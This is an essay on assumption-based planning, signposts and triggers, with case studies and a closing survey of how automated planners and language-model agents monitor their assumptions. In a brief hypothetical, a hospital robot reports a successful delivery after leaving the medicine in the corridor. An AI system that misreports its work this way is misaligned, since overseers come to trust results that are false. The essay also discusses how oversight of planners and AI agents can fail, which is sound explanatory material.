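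The value of a hedge also depends on what else the planners do. Suppose the river has a 20 per cent chance of failing, and an agreement with the upstream farms would halve that chance. Counting only the shortages during construction, a failure would cost 120 million without the site and 60 million with it. The expected cost is 24 million if the town does nothing, 12 million with either the agreement or the site, and 6 million with both. Whichever the town adopts first saves 12 million, but the second saves only 6 million. If each cost 7 million, the town should adopt only one.

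### When a hedge makes failure more likely

Dewar and colleagues warn that a badly handled hedge can defeat a shaping action. In their example, a person meets a wild animal, and the right shaping action is to stand still and look fierce. Backing away would be a hedge, because it gives the person a head start if the animal attacks, but it may also provoke the attack.

A hedge can make an assumption more likely to fail if the assumption concerns the behaviour of people who can see the hedge. Buying land on the coast has no effect on the rain, but the farmers upstream may hear about it, conclude that the town no longer needs their water, and refuse to limit what they take. If the river has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the site saves 6 million on average and costs 5 million, a net gain of 1 million. If news of the purchase raised the chance of failure to 12 per cent, the town would be slightly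 worse off than if it had not bought the site.

Dewar and colleagues conclude that planners may sometimes have to prepare hedges in complete secrecy, or delay any visible preparation until signposts show that the shaping has begun to fail. Waiting is reasonable for a hedge that works quickly, but it would make little sense for the town's site, which is valuable only because it saves time.

A visible hedge can also help. If the farmers were demanding a high price for leaving water in the river, they might accept less once the town had an alternative. An enemy who sees that the defenders have prepared for a surprise attack has less reason to try one. Before publishing a hedge, planners need to consider what each person who learns of it is likely to do.

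The timing of a shaping action can matter for the same reason. Dewar and colleagues suggest that opening diplomatic relations with Latvia might have helped break up the Soviet Union, but could have been counterproductive before serious cracks had appeared. Planners usually start shaping actions at once, but in a case like this they would do better to wait for a signpost.

Keeping a hedge secret prevents people from checking it. The council could hide the purchase from the farmers and still show it to the town's auditors. Whoever oversees a plan should see all its hedges, including the unpublished ones. Otherwise the overseer cannot tell whether the planner, human or AI, has prepared for a failure or only promised to.

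### One protected plan or several pathways

Shaping and hedging both start from a single plan that seems worth protecting. In *Supporting DMDU*, a guide to methods for decision making under deep uncertainty, Kwakkel and Haasnoot (2019) call this approach "protective adaptivity". The organisation carries out a basic plan, with contingency actions that begin if a trigger is reached. Kwakkel and Haasnoot contrast this with "dynamic adaptivity", in which the plan is a series of actions and the organisation moves to another when the current one is no longer good enough. The main example is adaptation pathways.

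Planners who use pathways find the tipping point of every available action and work out which actions could follow it. They draw the results like a metro map, where each action is a line that ends at its tipping point and stations mark where the organisation can change lines. In an example from Haasnoot and colleagues, the current policy starts missing its targets after four years. Actions A and D would then meet the targets for the rest of the century. Action B would meet them for only about five years, and action C would meet them for the rest of the century except in one climate scenario. A scorecard beside the map compares the costs and side effects of nine possible routes. A decision-maker might reasonably start with C if it was cheap, knowing that A and D would still be available.

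The map's main advantage is that it shows when one choice rules out another. Lake IJssel in the Netherlands protects the surrounding land from floods and stores fresh water for dry periods. As the sea rises, the authorities could either raise the dikes and let the lake rise too, so that excess water still drains into the sea by gravity, or keep the lake at its present level and install very large pumps. Choosing the pumps would rule out storing more fresh water by raising the lake. Planners who protected the flood plan and the water-supply plan separately might easily miss this conflict.

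Suppose again that the average flow of the town's river falls steadily from 100 units to 90 in year 12, so the council must order the plant by year 6. If repairs to leaking pipes would let the town manage on 85 units, the tipping point would move to year 18 and the council could order the plant in year 12. If it also already owned the site, it could wait until year 15. Together, the repairs and the early purchase of the site would give the council nine more years of readings before its most expensive decision.

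Pathways require more work in advance and are harder to use when there are many possible actions. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no guidance on picking promising routes from many, or on turning a map into a plan. They also criticise the approach that grew out of assumption-based planning for lacking guidance on how to order actions or choose between hedging now and waiting for a trigger.

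In *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support* (2016), Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker tried both a protected plan and pathways on an invented stretch of river modelled on the Waal, a branch of the Rhine. They developed the protected plan using robust decision making, with added signposts and triggers. They tested 14 policies in 70,000 model runs and ended with one adaptive plan. For the pathways, they used a search algorithm to examine 1,000 sequences of actions in 200,000 runs, and produced a map with 11 routes.

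The protected plan came from a few candidates tested in 5,000 runs each, while the pathways came from many candidates tested in an average of 200. Robust decision making showed much more clearly which combinations of conditions cause failure, and Kwakkel and colleagues used this to design a signpost that gave earlier notice. The pathways search covered far more of the possible plans and made the trade-offs between them easier to see. None of the 11 pathways beat the protected plan on every measure or lost to it on every measure. This is a single invented case, so it mainly shows that the two styles give planners different information.

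Protecting a single plan is the better choice when the plan is good, will probably last, and depends on only a few assumptions that might fail. A single plan is also easier to explain and approve. Pathways are more useful when the present plan will almost certainly stop working eventually and early choices are hard to undo, as with dikes and reservoirs.

Planners can combine both kinds of action, as Haasnoot and colleagues recommend. They choose a preferred pathway, protect it with signposts and contingency actions, and take the steps needed today to keep the other pathways open. Those steps are necessary because the other pathways also rest on assumptions. If someone built houses on the only suitable stretch of coast, the town could no longer switch to desalination, however early it noticed the river falling. Buying the site hedges against the river's failure, and it is also a shaping action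 because it protects the assumption that the town will have somewhere to build a desalination plant.

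## Whether organisations act on their signposts

A signpost is useful only if someone acts on it, and it is hard to establish how often organisations do. Dewar and colleagues conceded in 1993 that nothing done in the short term could "prove" a planning method. They thought that even following a plan for years would not settle the question unless a competing plan ran alongside it. An army cannot try both plans over the same 30 years, so they proposed an easier test: whether planners find the method useful. They judged it a success because the Army's doctrine and personnel planners were using it. But planners may like a method for reasons that have little to do with preventing surprises.

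Dewar admitted in 2002 that prevented surprises were difficult to measure directly, so he offered indirect evidence. His team had warned the manufacturer in late 2000 about relying on the economic boom. When the downturn came, the company was not fully prepared, but it was "not entirely surprised". After RAND pointed out the hidden assumption about long-range weapons, the Army revised its draft doctrine to stress the importance of keeping the American lead. Dewar also cited Shell's success with scenarios.

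This is weak evidence even for the method as a whole, because its developer chose the examples and nobody knows how these organisations would have fared without it. It is even weaker evidence about signposts, because the manufacturer and the Army were reacting to RAND's advice, not to a signpost, and Shell's response to its signpost in Moscow is unknown. Better evidence comes from public bodies that have recorded what they watched and what they did next.

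### The Dutch Signal Group

The Dutch Delta Programme set up a Signal Group of ten experts from research institutes. Haasnoot and colleagues describe its job as mapping outside developments and signalling when the programme should carry out or adjust parts of the plan. The group monitors developments including sea level, the flow of the Rhine and the Meuse, drought, heavy rain and land use. It normally reports once a year to the Delta Commissioner, who leads the programme.

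The group counted a trend or a change in frequency as a signal, and then advised on what the signal might mean. It did not set fixed thresholds that would require action. The programme also named eight indicators in 2018, but the group never monitored them systematically, according to an external evaluation (Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk, 2022, *Resultaten externe evaluatie Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma en aanbevelingen voor vervolg*).

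From 2017 on, the Signal Group's main early warning was that the sea might rise much faster after 2050 than the plan assumed. The ministry responsible for water strongly doubted that such a weak signal justified studying changes to the plan. The commissioner and the ministry eventually agreed on a joint research programme. Some of Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk's interviewees credited the group with this, while others said the research was already on its way.

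The research took six years. In June 2026 the minister reported the results to parliament in *Afronding Kennisprogramma zeespiegelstijging* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2026). He wrote that the present strategy of dikes and closable storm barriers could last a long time with enough space, sand, money and labour, and that sea-level rise would not force a decision to change it this century. The barriers near Rotterdam and in the Eastern Scheldt will wear out first, between 2070 and 2100, when the ministry expects the sea to be about 70 centimetres higher. If that is right, an expensive change of strategy in 2017 would have been premature, and research was a sensible response to a weak signal.

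The research also gave the plan figures that are closer to triggers. The researchers examined fixed amounts of sea-level rise, from half a metre to five metres, so their results remain valid when climate scientists revise their scenarios of when each level will arrive. They found that pumps will have to take over from natural drainage at the port of IJmuiden once the sea has risen 0.4 metres, and at the Afsluitdijk once it has risen 0.8 to 1 metre. Whoever monitors the plan can compare these figures with tide-gauge readings.

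The programme has done less well on fresh water. In November 2024 the Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma (2024) reported that low flows in the rivers of north-western Europe had fallen strongly since the mid-1990s. The Rhine's average summer flow was already at or below the low end of the range projected for 2050 in a dry climate scenario. The group studied ten rivers together, which makes a trend easier to distinguish from variation in any one river. It recommended research into whether to revise the scenarios and carry out freshwater measures sooner. It also warned that people taking more water from the rivers might explain part of the decline.

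By then, many of the measures the programme had already agreed on were late. *Zorgen over zoetwater* (2026), a report by the national audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, examined freshwater measures from the programme's first phase (2015–2021) and found that almost three-quarters had fallen behind schedule. The 15 measures in the main water system were three years late on average. Spending on the first phase reached 513 million euros against a budget of 365 million. The delays also affected monitoring, as a system for continuously measuring the flow in a branch of the Rhine was four years late.

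The minister had regarded these measures as easy to carry out, and many were already planned before the programme adopted them. The Algemene Rekenkamer found that measures often ran on time when the minister shared the cost and involved regional authorities early. This suggests that delays were due more to a lack of money and local consent than to a lack of warning.

In the summer of 2026 the Rhine fell to about its lowest level in 80 years and the government declared a water shortage. That September the commissioner, Co Verdaas, presented the programme's second six-yearly review. *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that he called for the country to raise spending on water from about 1 per cent of national income to at least 2 per cent, and to start preparing now to replace the storm barrier near Rotterdam. Preparing early is compatible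 with the minister's letter, because the barrier will need replacing whether or not the sea rises faster, and the work has a long lead time.

The review is the clearest change of course in the programme so far, but no trigger prompted it. *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, a statement by the regional water authority HHNK, records that the review began in mid-2023. That was more than a year before the Signal Group warned about low flows. The programme's rule is to adjust its strategies every year if necessary and every six years if possible, and it has mostly waited for the sixth year. The commissioner can only recommend measures. The minister and the regional authorities decide on them, and have yet to show whether they will pay for them.

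Part of the problem was that few people had heard of the Signal Group. Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk surveyed the officials and specialists who work on the programme, and two-thirds of the 152 who replied did not know the group. Only 4 per cent of those invited replied, and they were probably more interested than the rest, so the share of all those invited who did not know it may well be higher. Of the 15 people interviewed, six seriously doubted the group's value, though none of them doubted that the programme needed someone to watch for signals.

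The commissioner has since given the group a multi-year plan and a small core team, but the group still has no authority to start anything. It now also includes institutes that study society and public health, according to the Delta Programme's *Signal Group*. Petersen, who led the evaluation, became the group's chair in January 2024.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's plan ties its monitoring more closely to particular works. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The plan set out which defences the estuary would need as the sea rose, and how long each would take to build. About every five years, the agency checks ten indicators, including sea level, the height of storm surges, the condition of the river walls and how often the Thames Barrier closes. It reviews the whole plan about every ten years.

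One indicator, the number of times the barrier closed, was soon easy to misinterpret. In the winter of 2013–14 the barrier closed 50 times, roughly the most that engineers think it can manage in a year without becoming less reliable. But 41 of those closures were for river floods, when the operators shut out the tide so that rainwater coming down the Thames had room to drain. Because the sea had not suddenly risen, the agency did not bring forward a new barrier. An automatic trigger at 50 closures would have started a very expensive project for the wrong reason. The agency plans to stop closing the barrier for river floods in the 2030s, to save its closures for storm surges.

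The first five-yearly check left the plan largely as it was, but the ten-year review changed it. Stone reported in *London flood defence plan brought forward by 15 years* that in 2023 the agency moved the next major improvement to London's defences to an earlier date because projections of sea-level rise had increased. The walls upstream of the barrier must now be raised by 2050 instead of 2065. The agency also wants a decision by 2040 on how to replace or improve the barrier itself, so that the new or improved barrier is in service by 2070.

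This is probably the best long-running example of a review that changed a plan well before the plan failed. It is limited as evidence about signposts, because the agency was responding more to new projections than to gauge readings, and because the review has so far changed only the plan's dates. Many of the river walls belong to private owners, who will have to pay to raise them, and it will be years before anyone can tell whether they have done so in time.

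### Counting programmes that adapted

Individual cases cannot show how common either outcome is. The largest body of evidence comes from adaptive management, an approach to running fisheries, forests and rivers in which managers treat a policy as an experiment, monitor the results and adjust. Unlike in assumption-based planning, managers deliberately vary what they do in order to learn, but both approaches depend on people changing course when the monitoring shows a need to.

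Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist who helped found adaptive management, reviewed its record in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (2007). He knew of more than 100 attempts to apply it and considered most of them failures because the managers never carried out an experimental programme. In the few cases where they did, the monitoring had serious problems. Walters attributed these problems to a lack of money for monitoring, decision-makers who would not admit that they were uncertain, and a shortage of people willing to do the long and complicated work of organising a programme.

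A later review of the scientific literature, Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer's *Adaptive management of biological systems* (2013), was no more encouraging. It found 1,336 articles on adaptive management, of which only 61 claimed to put the approach into practice. These described 54 separate projects, and 13 of those had published monitoring data to support them.

Walters counted experiments that never began. Westgate and colleagues counted publications, so they would have missed a park manager who changed course without writing about it. Neither figure therefore gives the share of organisations that ignored a warning, but the counts do show that most programmes stopped before a reading could have changed anything.

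Fischman and Ruhl (2016), in *Judging adaptive management practices of U.S. agencies*, analysed US federal court opinions on agencies' adaptive management plans up to the start of 2015. The judges most often criticised plans for lacking clear objectives, monitoring thresholds, and defined actions to take when a threshold was crossed. Fischman and Ruhl call this "AM-lite". An agency could get a project approved by promising to monitor and adapt, without committing itself to any particular action. Plans that end up in court are likely to be worse than average, but any planner who needs an overseer's approval has the same incentive.

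### The Christmas Island pipistrelle

In 1984 the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a tiny bat, was common across the island, an Australian territory south of Java. A survey ten years later found that it had declined, and further surveys, which used ultrasonic detectors to pick up the bats' calls, followed the decline for another 15 years. By 2006 bat activity had fallen by about 90 per cent. The government had listed the species as endangered and adopted a recovery plan, but nobody established what was killing the bats.

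In January 2009 researchers estimated that perhaps 20 bats were left, and urged the government to catch some and breed them in captivity. The government set up an expert group to advise it, and the environment minister approved a rescue attempt at the start of July. The team began work in August but found only one bat, which it failed to catch. The detectors last recorded a call on 26 August 2009.

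The signpost was measurable, it showed the decline early, and its readings supported only one conclusion. But nobody had decided in advance how far the numbers could fall before the government would start a captive colony, so the scientists had to argue for one when there was hardly any time left. Almost all the remaining bats disappeared in the roughly seven months between the warning and the government's attempt, a delay that would have done little harm ten years earlier.

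*Acting fast helps avoid extinction* (Martin, Nally et al., 2012) compares the pipistrelle with another Australian species, the orange-bellied parrot. In 2010 monitoring indicated that the parrot would probably die out in the wild within a few years. Its recovery team quickly decided to take more wild birds into captivity, and the species survives. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because keepers had been breeding the parrot since the 1980s, while nobody had bred the pipistrelle. In the terms of assumption-based planning, the parrot's managers already had a hedge. Martin and colleagues conclude that monitoring has to be linked to decisions, and that institutions have to be accountable for making them.

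### Hospital admissions in Austin

Austin, Texas, did decide in advance how to respond. In May 2020 the city and the surrounding county adopted five alert stages for COVID-19, each with its own advice on gatherings, businesses and masks. The signpost was the seven-day average of daily COVID-19 admissions to the area's hospitals. Admissions give earlier warning than the number of patients in intensive care, and they are less affected than case counts by how many people get tested.

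*Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) explains how researchers at the University of Texas chose the triggers. To settle the trade-off between false and missed alarms in advance, they simulated many possible epidemics in the city, using different trigger values for moving between stages. For each set of values, they recorded how often the epidemic overwhelmed intensive care and how long the strictest measures lasted. They then picked the values that minimised the time under the strictest measures while making it very unlikely that hospitals would run out of room.

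The early triggers were an average of 20 admissions a day for Stage 4 and 70 for Stage 5. Austin moved to Stage 4 in mid-June 2020, soon after the average passed 20. The average peaked at about 75 in early July and then fell, but local officials did not declare Stage 5 that summer. They later lowered the Stage 5 trigger to 50 and declared Stage 5 on 23 December, when the winter wave reached that level.

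Most of what followed from a stage in Austin was advice, although people often describe such triggers as binding. The state government controlled the rules for businesses. When the city and county ordered restaurants to stop serving diners indoors late at night over the New Year holiday, the state sued, and the Texas Supreme Court blocked the order on 1 January 2021. Local leaders had acted within days of the trigger, but they lacked the authority to enforce the order.

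The Austin area had the lowest COVID-19 death rate of the large Texas cities, but its hospitals came under severe strain in January 2021, when the city opened an overflow site in its convention centre, and again that August, when the region had only a few intensive care beds free. The alert system may have contributed to the low death rate, but Austin's population is also younger and richer than those of most of the other cities. The fall in admissions in July 2020 could also be due to the state, which had closed bars in late June and required masks a week later. Yang and colleagues found that their triggers performed better than several alternatives, including one that France used, but their simulations assumed that the public would comply.

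### A threshold that Anthropic met on expectation

Several AI companies have published safety policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company commits to having stronger safeguards in place. Reaching a threshold is the trigger for revisiting the assumption that the present safeguards are good enough. The signposts are mostly the results of tests on new models.

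The companies have sometimes acted before a threshold was clearly met. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model could give serious help to someone making biological or similar weapons, though it had not established this. OpenAI did much the same two months later with its ChatGPT agent. Both companies interpreted ambiguous evidence cautiously, and both had decided beforehand what the safeguards would be. However, about a week before it acted, Anthropic had amended its policy so that the new security standard no longer had to cover some kinds of threat from insiders. A company that sets the trigger, judges whether it has been met and carries out the response can also change what the response requires.

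A more recent case is the threshold in Anthropic's policy for AI progress that AI itself has accelerated, which applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. In November 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended S-1, the document that an American company gives investors before selling its shares to the public. It said the decision was "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

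Five days earlier the independent evaluator METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Both statements can be true, because faster progress on well-specified tasks may fall short of what the threshold requires. But they show how much depends on interpretation. METR and company staff had much the same evidence, yet METR described an acceleration already under way, while Anthropic based its decision on one it expected.

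Allowing a trigger to fire on an expectation helps when the danger grows quickly, because a company that had to wait for proof might get it too late. But expectations are easy to adjust. Anyone in Austin could average seven daily figures to see whether the city had passed 50, whereas outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectations this way. The company also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. If Anthropic had decided that the threshold was still some way off, outsiders would have found it hard to prove otherwise.

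The legal setting may also have mattered. A company is liable to investors for misleading statements in an S-1, so it has a stronger reason to disclose a risk early there than in a voluntary safety report. An overseer could create a similar incentive by requiring the company to record its forecast, the evidence for it and the date of the next decision, and then comparing the forecast with what happened.

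### Agreement, authority and cost

| Case | Action agreed beforehand? | Who could act | Cost of acting | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch sea level | No | Minister, on the commissioner's advice | Low for research, very high for new defences | Six years of research |
| Dutch fresh water | Partly: a list of works, but no trigger | Minister and regional authorities | Hundreds of millions of euros | Works about three years late |
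| Thames | Yes, with dates | Environment Agency and owners of river walls | Low to change the dates, high to raise the walls | Dates 15 years earlier |
| Pipistrelle | No | Environment minister | Modest | Rescue attempt seven months after the warning, too late |
| Austin | Yes, with numbers | City and county, within state limits | High for businesses | New stage within days, mostly as advice |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Yes, but the trigger rests on judgement | The company | Mostly unknown to outsiders | Threshold declared met |

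Agreeing on the action beforehand seems to help, since Austin reacted in days while the Australian government took months over a much cheaper step. But it is not enough, because the Dutch freshwater works had approval and a budget and still ran late. Cost explains part of the difference. In each of the public cases, the quick responses were cheap, such as commissioning research, changing a date or issuing advice. A cheap response to a weak signal is often right, but it can let an organisation feel that it has acted when it has yet to make the expensive decision.

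Authority matters because several bodies usually have to act on a warning. A Dutch signal goes from the experts to the commissioner, then to the minister, to parliament for the money and to the regional authorities for much of the work. If each of the five independently had an 80 per cent chance of doing its part on time, all five would do so only about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). Giving the monitor the power to act would shorten the chain, but false alarms would do more harm because nobody would be able to question a reading like the 50 closures of the Thames Barrier.

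These six cases cannot show how often organisations act on their signposts, because somebody thought each one worth writing about. An organisation that lets a species die out attracts more attention than one that responds promptly and avoids trouble.

Records of past delays can make a plan's timing more accurate. The invented town's council had to order its desalination plant by year 6 to have it running in year 12, assuming it decided at once and the builders finished on schedule. If the town's works run three years late, as those in the Dutch main water system did on average, the lead time is nine years and the council has to order the plant by year 3. Planners can usually check their own organisation's records to see how long it took to act on the last few warnings.

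## Computer planners that monitor their own assumptions

A computer program can carry out a plan, check the plan's assumptions and revise it within seconds, without waiting for government approval or funding. Researchers in artificial intelligence have studied when such a program can detect that an assumption has failed. Much of this work belongs to *automated planning*, in which a program receives a goal and a description of the available actions, then chooses which actions to take and in what order.

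Some of these researchers call their method "assumption-based planning", a name they adopted independently of RAND. Davis-Mendelow, Baier and McIlraith (2013), in a conference paper also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, note that researchers in automated planning have used the name for several different things. As in RAND's method, though, the plan is good only if certain assertions turn out to be true.

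### States, actions and preconditions

An automated planner represents the world as a list of facts, such as "the taxi is downtown". A *state* is a complete assignment of true or false to these facts. Each action has *preconditions*, the facts that must be true before the planner can use it, and *effects*, the facts it changes. Pellier and Fiorino (2004), in another paper called *Assumption-Based Planning*, give the example of a taxi that can drive to the park only if it is downtown and has at least 10 units of fuel. After the drive, the planner deletes the fact that the taxi is downtown, adds the fact that it is at the park, and lowers the fuel by 10 units. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions are true when the action starts and the goal is true at the end.

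A planner can check this step by step if it knows the starting state, but often it doesn't. Davis-Mendelow and colleagues consider someone at the office who is planning the trip home but does not know whether the subway is running and cannot find out. The only plan certain to work is to walk. A planner that assumes the subway is running can produce a much better plan.

Davis-Mendelow and colleagues define an assumption-based plan as a list of assumptions and a sequence of actions. Every course of events that fits the assumptions must reach the goal, and at least one such course must exist, since otherwise an impossible assumption would make any plan acceptable. A planner free to assume anything could assume that the goal had already been met, so the researchers let the user limit which facts it may assume. They also propose preferring plans with more reasonable assumptions.

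Assumptions make planning easier for the computer as well. The memory needed to find a plan that works in every possible starting state can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If the planner may assume any uncertain fact, the problem is no harder than ordinary planning with full information.

Pellier and Fiorino use assumptions to divide work among several programs. When a precondition of one program's plan is not met, that program assumes it and passes it to the others as a new goal. For example, a taxi program with no fuel can still propose a trip to the park. Another program offers the fuel but adds the condition that someone has to pay for the taxi, and a third program pays. In RAND's terms, the other programs are taking shaping actions.

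### Plans that reveal their own failures

A planner that makes assumptions needs a monitor, because some of them will be wrong. Albore and Bertoli (2004), in *Generating Safe Assumption-Based Plans for Partially Observable, Nondeterministic Domains*, showed that a monitor cannot always do this job. While a plan is running, it may be impossible to tell whether an assumption has failed in a way that endangers the plan. They call a plan *safe* if it meets two conditions:

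1. The plan succeeds whenever its assumption holds.
2. If the assumption fails in a way that endangers success, a suitable monitor is guaranteed to detect the failure.

A hypothetical hospital robot carries medicine from the pharmacy to a ward 20 metres away. Its planner assumes that the ward door, 15 metres along the corridor, is open. The robot measures distance by counting the turns of its wheels.

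Under a simple plan, the robot drives forward 20 metres and puts the medicine down. This works if the door is open, but if it is closed, the robot drives up to it and the wheels spin in place for the last five metres. The counter still reads 20 metres, so the monitor cannot detect the failure, and the robot leaves the medicine in the corridor and reports a successful delivery.

A more careful plan has the robot stop after 14 metres, point a distance sensor at the doorway, and drive on only if the way is clear. A closed door then produces a different reading from an open one, so the monitor can trigger replanning. Both plans succeed if the door is open, but only the careful plan is safe. In general, a plan is unsafe if a run that fails because of a false assumption can produce exactly the same observations as a run in which the assumption holds.

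The definition excludes failures that do no harm. If the planner had assumed that every door on the corridor was open, a closed linen-room door would make that assumption false. But the robot does not use the linen room, so the monitor would not need to interrupt it. RAND's negation test would give the same result, since the assumption that the linen-room door is open is not load-bearing.

Whether anyone can monitor an assumption therefore depends partly on the actions in the plan. In RAND's method, planners look for signposts after the plan is finished, when it may be too late. In the simple delivery plan, the robot never does anything that would make a closed door look different from an open one, so nobody could find a signpost among its readings. Someone would have to fit a sensor to the door or change the plan. An overseer who wants to monitor a plan may sometimes do better to ask for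 a different plan, even a slightly slower one, than for more signposts.

Albore and Bertoli extended an existing planner so that it produced only safe plans, and compared it with the unsafe version. With an unsafe plan, the program may have to plan again whenever it cannot rule out a failure, even if nothing has gone wrong. In their experiments, safe plans kept replanning to a minimum, and the planner still generated plans efficiently. They used a deliberately simple language for stating assumptions, so safe plans may be harder to generate when the assumptions are complicated.

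A safe plan can still reveal a failure too late. Suppose the hospital robot's battery lasts for 60 metres, and another route to the ward runs 40 metres from the pharmacy. If the robot discovers the closed door after 14 metres, it has to drive 14 metres back and then 40 metres along the other route, a total of 68 metres. If its sensor can detect the closed door from 8 metres along the corridor, the total is 56 metres and the medicine arrives. The planner has to count back from the last point where the robot can still change course, just as a town has to count back from its tipping point.

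### Choosing what to check and when

Checking a plan's assumptions takes time or money even when a computer does it. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (Boutilier 2013, first presented in 2000) examines which preconditions are worth checking and when. A program that checked all of them at every step would waste effort and might react to a traffic jam that will clear hours before the driver arrives. Waiting for an action to fail requires no checks, but the program's remaining options may be poor by then.

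Boutilier compares the cost of a check with the chance that its result will change the plan. Suppose a van is travelling from A through B to C, and the driver could check at B whether the road ahead is closed. If P is the probability that it is closed, then:

value of the check = P × (value of the best plan if the driver is warned − value of the trip if the driver is not)

If P is 10 per cent, and a warned driver loses 20 minutes on a detour while an unwarned driver loses 60, the check saves an average of 0.10 × 40, or 4 minutes. The driver should therefore make the check if it takes 2 minutes.

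The driver could also check before leaving A, where an alternative route would add only 5 minutes. But if the driver is going to check at B anyway, the earlier check saves only 15 minutes, and only if the road has already closed when the driver leaves A. If the chance of that is 5 per cent, the extra check saves less than a minute on average, and the driver should skip it. The value of a check thus depends on which later checks the program will make.

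This dependence makes the exact calculation extremely slow. On the computers of the time, Boutilier needed 2.7 hours to solve one problem with three steps, and he gave up on another after 21 hours. His approximation treats each precondition as if it were the only one that could fail, then combines the answers. It solved the first problem in about six seconds and a plan with 400 steps in about four hours. On the three-step problem, the value of its decisions was on average within 5 per cent of the best possible, and about 15 per cent below it in the worst case. He could not make this comparison for longer plans because nobody could calculate the best decisions for them.

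Considering preconditions separately can miss their combined risk. If 400 preconditions each have a 99.9 per cent chance of holding, no single one is a reason to stop, but the chance that all 400 hold is only 67 per cent. Boutilier therefore added a correction for the combined risk. In a five-step problem, the correction improved results by nearly 11 per cent on average when each precondition had an 80 to 90 per cent chance of holding.

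The method needs the probability of each failure, the accuracy of each check, and the value of the best alternative at every point in the plan. It also treats failures as independent. Planners under deep uncertainty rarely have these numbers, but they can still use the main idea, which is that a check has no value if no result would change what anyone does.

### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

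Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a machine will complete its task or stay out of danger. The proof is about a simplified model of the machine and its surroundings, so it applies only while the real world resembles the model. *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification* (Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues, 2022) calls the assumptions that connect the model to the real world *implicit*, because they do not appear in the model used for planning.

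Gorostiaga and colleagues give the example of a drone that searches for a missing person by photographing one zone after another. The planner counts a zone as searched once the camera has photographed it. But if the drone is tilted or off target, the picture may miss part of the zone. The plan would then run to the end, and the rescuers would wrongly believe that the drone had searched everywhere. Gorostiaga and colleagues call this a "silent mission failure". Their monitor checks that the drone stays close to its target and tilts by less than about three degrees while it takes each picture, and it records every violation for review after the flight.

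In a second, simulated mission, the drone patrolled three places and the monitor predicted its path from its position, its motion and the wind. The researchers gradually increased the wind. On the second trip from A to B, the monitor predicted that the drone would miss B by more than 100 metres, and the program recalculated the path until it found one that would reach B. Later the wind became too strong and the drone returned to its launch point. Predicting the miss gave the program some time to change the path before it happened, but the prediction relied on a model of the drone's flight, which added further assumptions.

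A monitor often cannot be certain whether an assumption holds. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem in vehicles controlled by neural networks, programs that learn from examples. A proof that such a vehicle is safe may assume that it started in a suitable position, that it moves as the equations predict, and that its sensors are reasonably accurate. Each monitor estimates the probability that its own assumption holds, and the method combines these estimates into one.

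If the proof needs two assumptions, the simplest method is to multiply their confidences, so 90 and 80 per cent give 72 per cent. This is correct if the two assumptions are independent and the monitors are well calibrated, meaning that an assumption holds 90 per cent of the time when its monitor gives a confidence of 90 per cent.

When a plan needs both assumptions to hold, ignoring a common cause of failure usually makes the combined confidence too low, which is fairly harmless. Ignoring it is more dangerous when the plan needs only one of the two, as the invented town needs either its river or its neighbour. In the earlier example, a regional drought could affect both, and a monitor that treated them as independent would calculate only an eighth of the true chance of a shortage.

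Ruchkin and colleagues tested their method in two simulations. In 2,002 runs, an underpowered car had to roll back and forth in a valley until it had enough speed to climb out within a time limit. In another 194 runs, an underwater vehicle had to follow a pipeline at a distance of 10 to 50 metres, with a one-in-three chance that a fin would jam. They measured how often a monitor assigned higher confidence to a situation that turned out safe than to one that did not, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

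| Test | Monitor of the starting or current position | Monitor of motion and sensors | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley | 70% | 67% | 78% |
| Underwater vehicle | 80% | 66% | 82% |

Combining the monitors clearly helped with the car but made little difference to the underwater vehicle. A statistical method trained on past readings from both monitors scored 92 per cent for the underwater vehicle but only 76 per cent for the car. Some alarms were unnecessary, because the car still succeeded in 18 per cent of the runs where an assumption had failed, and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in 6 per cent.

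Because the proof shows that the vehicle is safe whenever the assumptions hold, the chance of safety is at least as high as the chance that they hold. If a monitor's confidence in the assumptions is never too high, it is therefore never too high as a measure of safety either. Building such a monitor was harder. When the researchers adjusted the monitors to be more cautious, the combined confidence became more cautious for the underwater vehicle, but for the car it was still too high when the monitors were most confident. They suggest using the confidence as an early warning and not as the final test of safety.

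### Agents built on language models

Since 2025 many planners have been *agents* built on language models. These agents write their own plans and carry them out with software tools, and they often fail in long tasks because they do not check their assumptions. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that were wrong about which folder they were working in, who owned a file or how much of the task they had finished. Each action could look reasonable, but the errors accumulated because the agent never rechecked its earlier assumptions.

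Developers have responded by adding checks at different times. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, compares them. A check before the plan starts can prevent irreversible harm, but it needs the complete plan. A check before each action also works for agents that plan as they go, but it cannot cover steps not yet planned. A check after the task is useful for audits but cannot prevent harm during that task.

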